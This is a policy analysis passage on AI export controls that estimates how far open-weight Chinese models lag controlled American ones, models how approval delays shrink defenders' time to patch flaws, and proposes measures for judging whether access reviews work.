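How long a control can delay foreign access to a capability depends on how soon an equally capable model becomes available outside the control. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing them with the best controlled models gives a rough estimate of the lag for both open-weight and Chinese models.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) relays an assessment that K3 was about equal to the best public models of early 2026, which implies a lag of roughly half a year. Lawfare gives a less specific estimate, that K3 is within one generation of the leading American models. Both estimates are rough, and Chinese and American developers have released newer models since.

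The comparison with public models understates the American lead, because developers keep some of their strongest models for selected partners or for their own use. In April, Anthropic had a model that was better at hacking than any the public could buy. The gap also varies by skill. A model that is six months behind overall could be two months behind in finding software flaws or a year behind in biology.

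For some tasks the delay may be much shorter. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks of Anthropic limiting Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open-weight models. This is good evidence that parts of the ability were already widely available. It is weaker evidence that the older models could replace Mythos, because reproducing a result that someone else has shown to be possible is easier than finding hundreds of new flaws without such help.

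Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the reversal of the June order showed how hard it is to sustain a restriction while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That availability may have added to the pressure on officials. But they ended the order after Anthropic had built a new classifier and made several commitments, so they may also have decided that they had got enough of what they wanted.

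The Chinese government can also affect the gap. If it stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models, foreign customers would have fewer substitutes. For now, its October draft would instead give open-source releases an automatic licence.

### What the delay is worth

A control on a single model therefore gives defenders months, at most, before others have something similar. If defenders use the controlled model in that time to find and repair flaws, attackers will find fewer of them when they catch up. Otherwise, the control will only delay the same attacks by half a year.

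A simple formula shows how a slow review can use up the benefit. Let D be the number of months before attackers have an equal model, W the number of months defenders wait for permission, and r the number of flaws they can repair each month:

repairs before attackers catch up = r × (D − W)

Suppose the Paris bank has 200 serious flaws that it can find only with the new model, and it can repair 40 a month. Suppose also that attackers will have an equally capable model in six months.

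| Time the bank waits for approval | Flaws repaired in time | Flaws left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 0 |
| 2 months, about BIS's average in 2025 | 160 | 40 |
| 3 months, the legal limit | 120 | 80 |
| 6 months, as many companies report | 0 | 200 |

The numbers are invented, apart from the waiting times, but the relationship holds generally. Each month a defender spends in the queue shortens the head start by a month. Leaks also shorten it, because attackers get the ability sooner. If someone copied the model after three months, a bank that had waited two months would have time to repair only 40 flaws.

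This is a strong argument for giving trusted defenders access quickly, and it counts against blocking all foreigners at once, as happened in June. That shutdown could still have given Anthropic time to repair its safeguards, though it gave the bank no extra time.

Delay has a different value for other risks. If the government wants to keep a technical lead over a rival, delay helps even if nobody uses the time to fix anything. A six-month lead may matter a great deal in a fast-moving field, although rivals will also be working during that time. If the worry is biological weapons, a few months may achieve little, because developing a vaccine or improving disease surveillance usually takes longer than finding and patching a software flaw. Controls on each new model could preserve a gap for years, but only if the leading developers stayed ahead.

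### Signs that a review is working

Officials could measure most of this. The number of prosecutions is a poor sign on its own, because it can rise when investigators improve or when smuggling increases. Rates and waiting times would be more informative:

| Measure | A review is working if | A review is failing if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test applications by customers who should be refused | Developers reject nearly all of them | Many get accounts |
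| Time between a violation and its discovery | It falls from months to days | Officials learn of violations from the press |
| Source of reports | Developers report most violations themselves | Outsiders find most of them |
| Waiting time for defenders in allied countries | Days or weeks | It approaches the time attackers need to catch up |
| Time until an uncontrolled model matches a controlled one | It stays long enough for repairs | It shrinks to weeks |
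| Serious flaws repaired during that time | Most of those found | Reports pile up without repairs |
| Legitimate users blocked by mistake | Few, with access restored quickly | Many, with no way to appeal |

Officials should compare models using the same tests each time, run without safeguards. They should also record the results before a rule takes effect. Otherwise they could not tell whether the rule had lengthened the gap or American developers had just made unusually fast progress that year.

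Some of the measures can conflict. A developer could score well on the first row of the table by refusing almost all foreign applicants, including every suspicious one, but banks and hospitals abroad would then go without the model. BIS could publish refusals and waiting times together, as totals that do not identify any customer.
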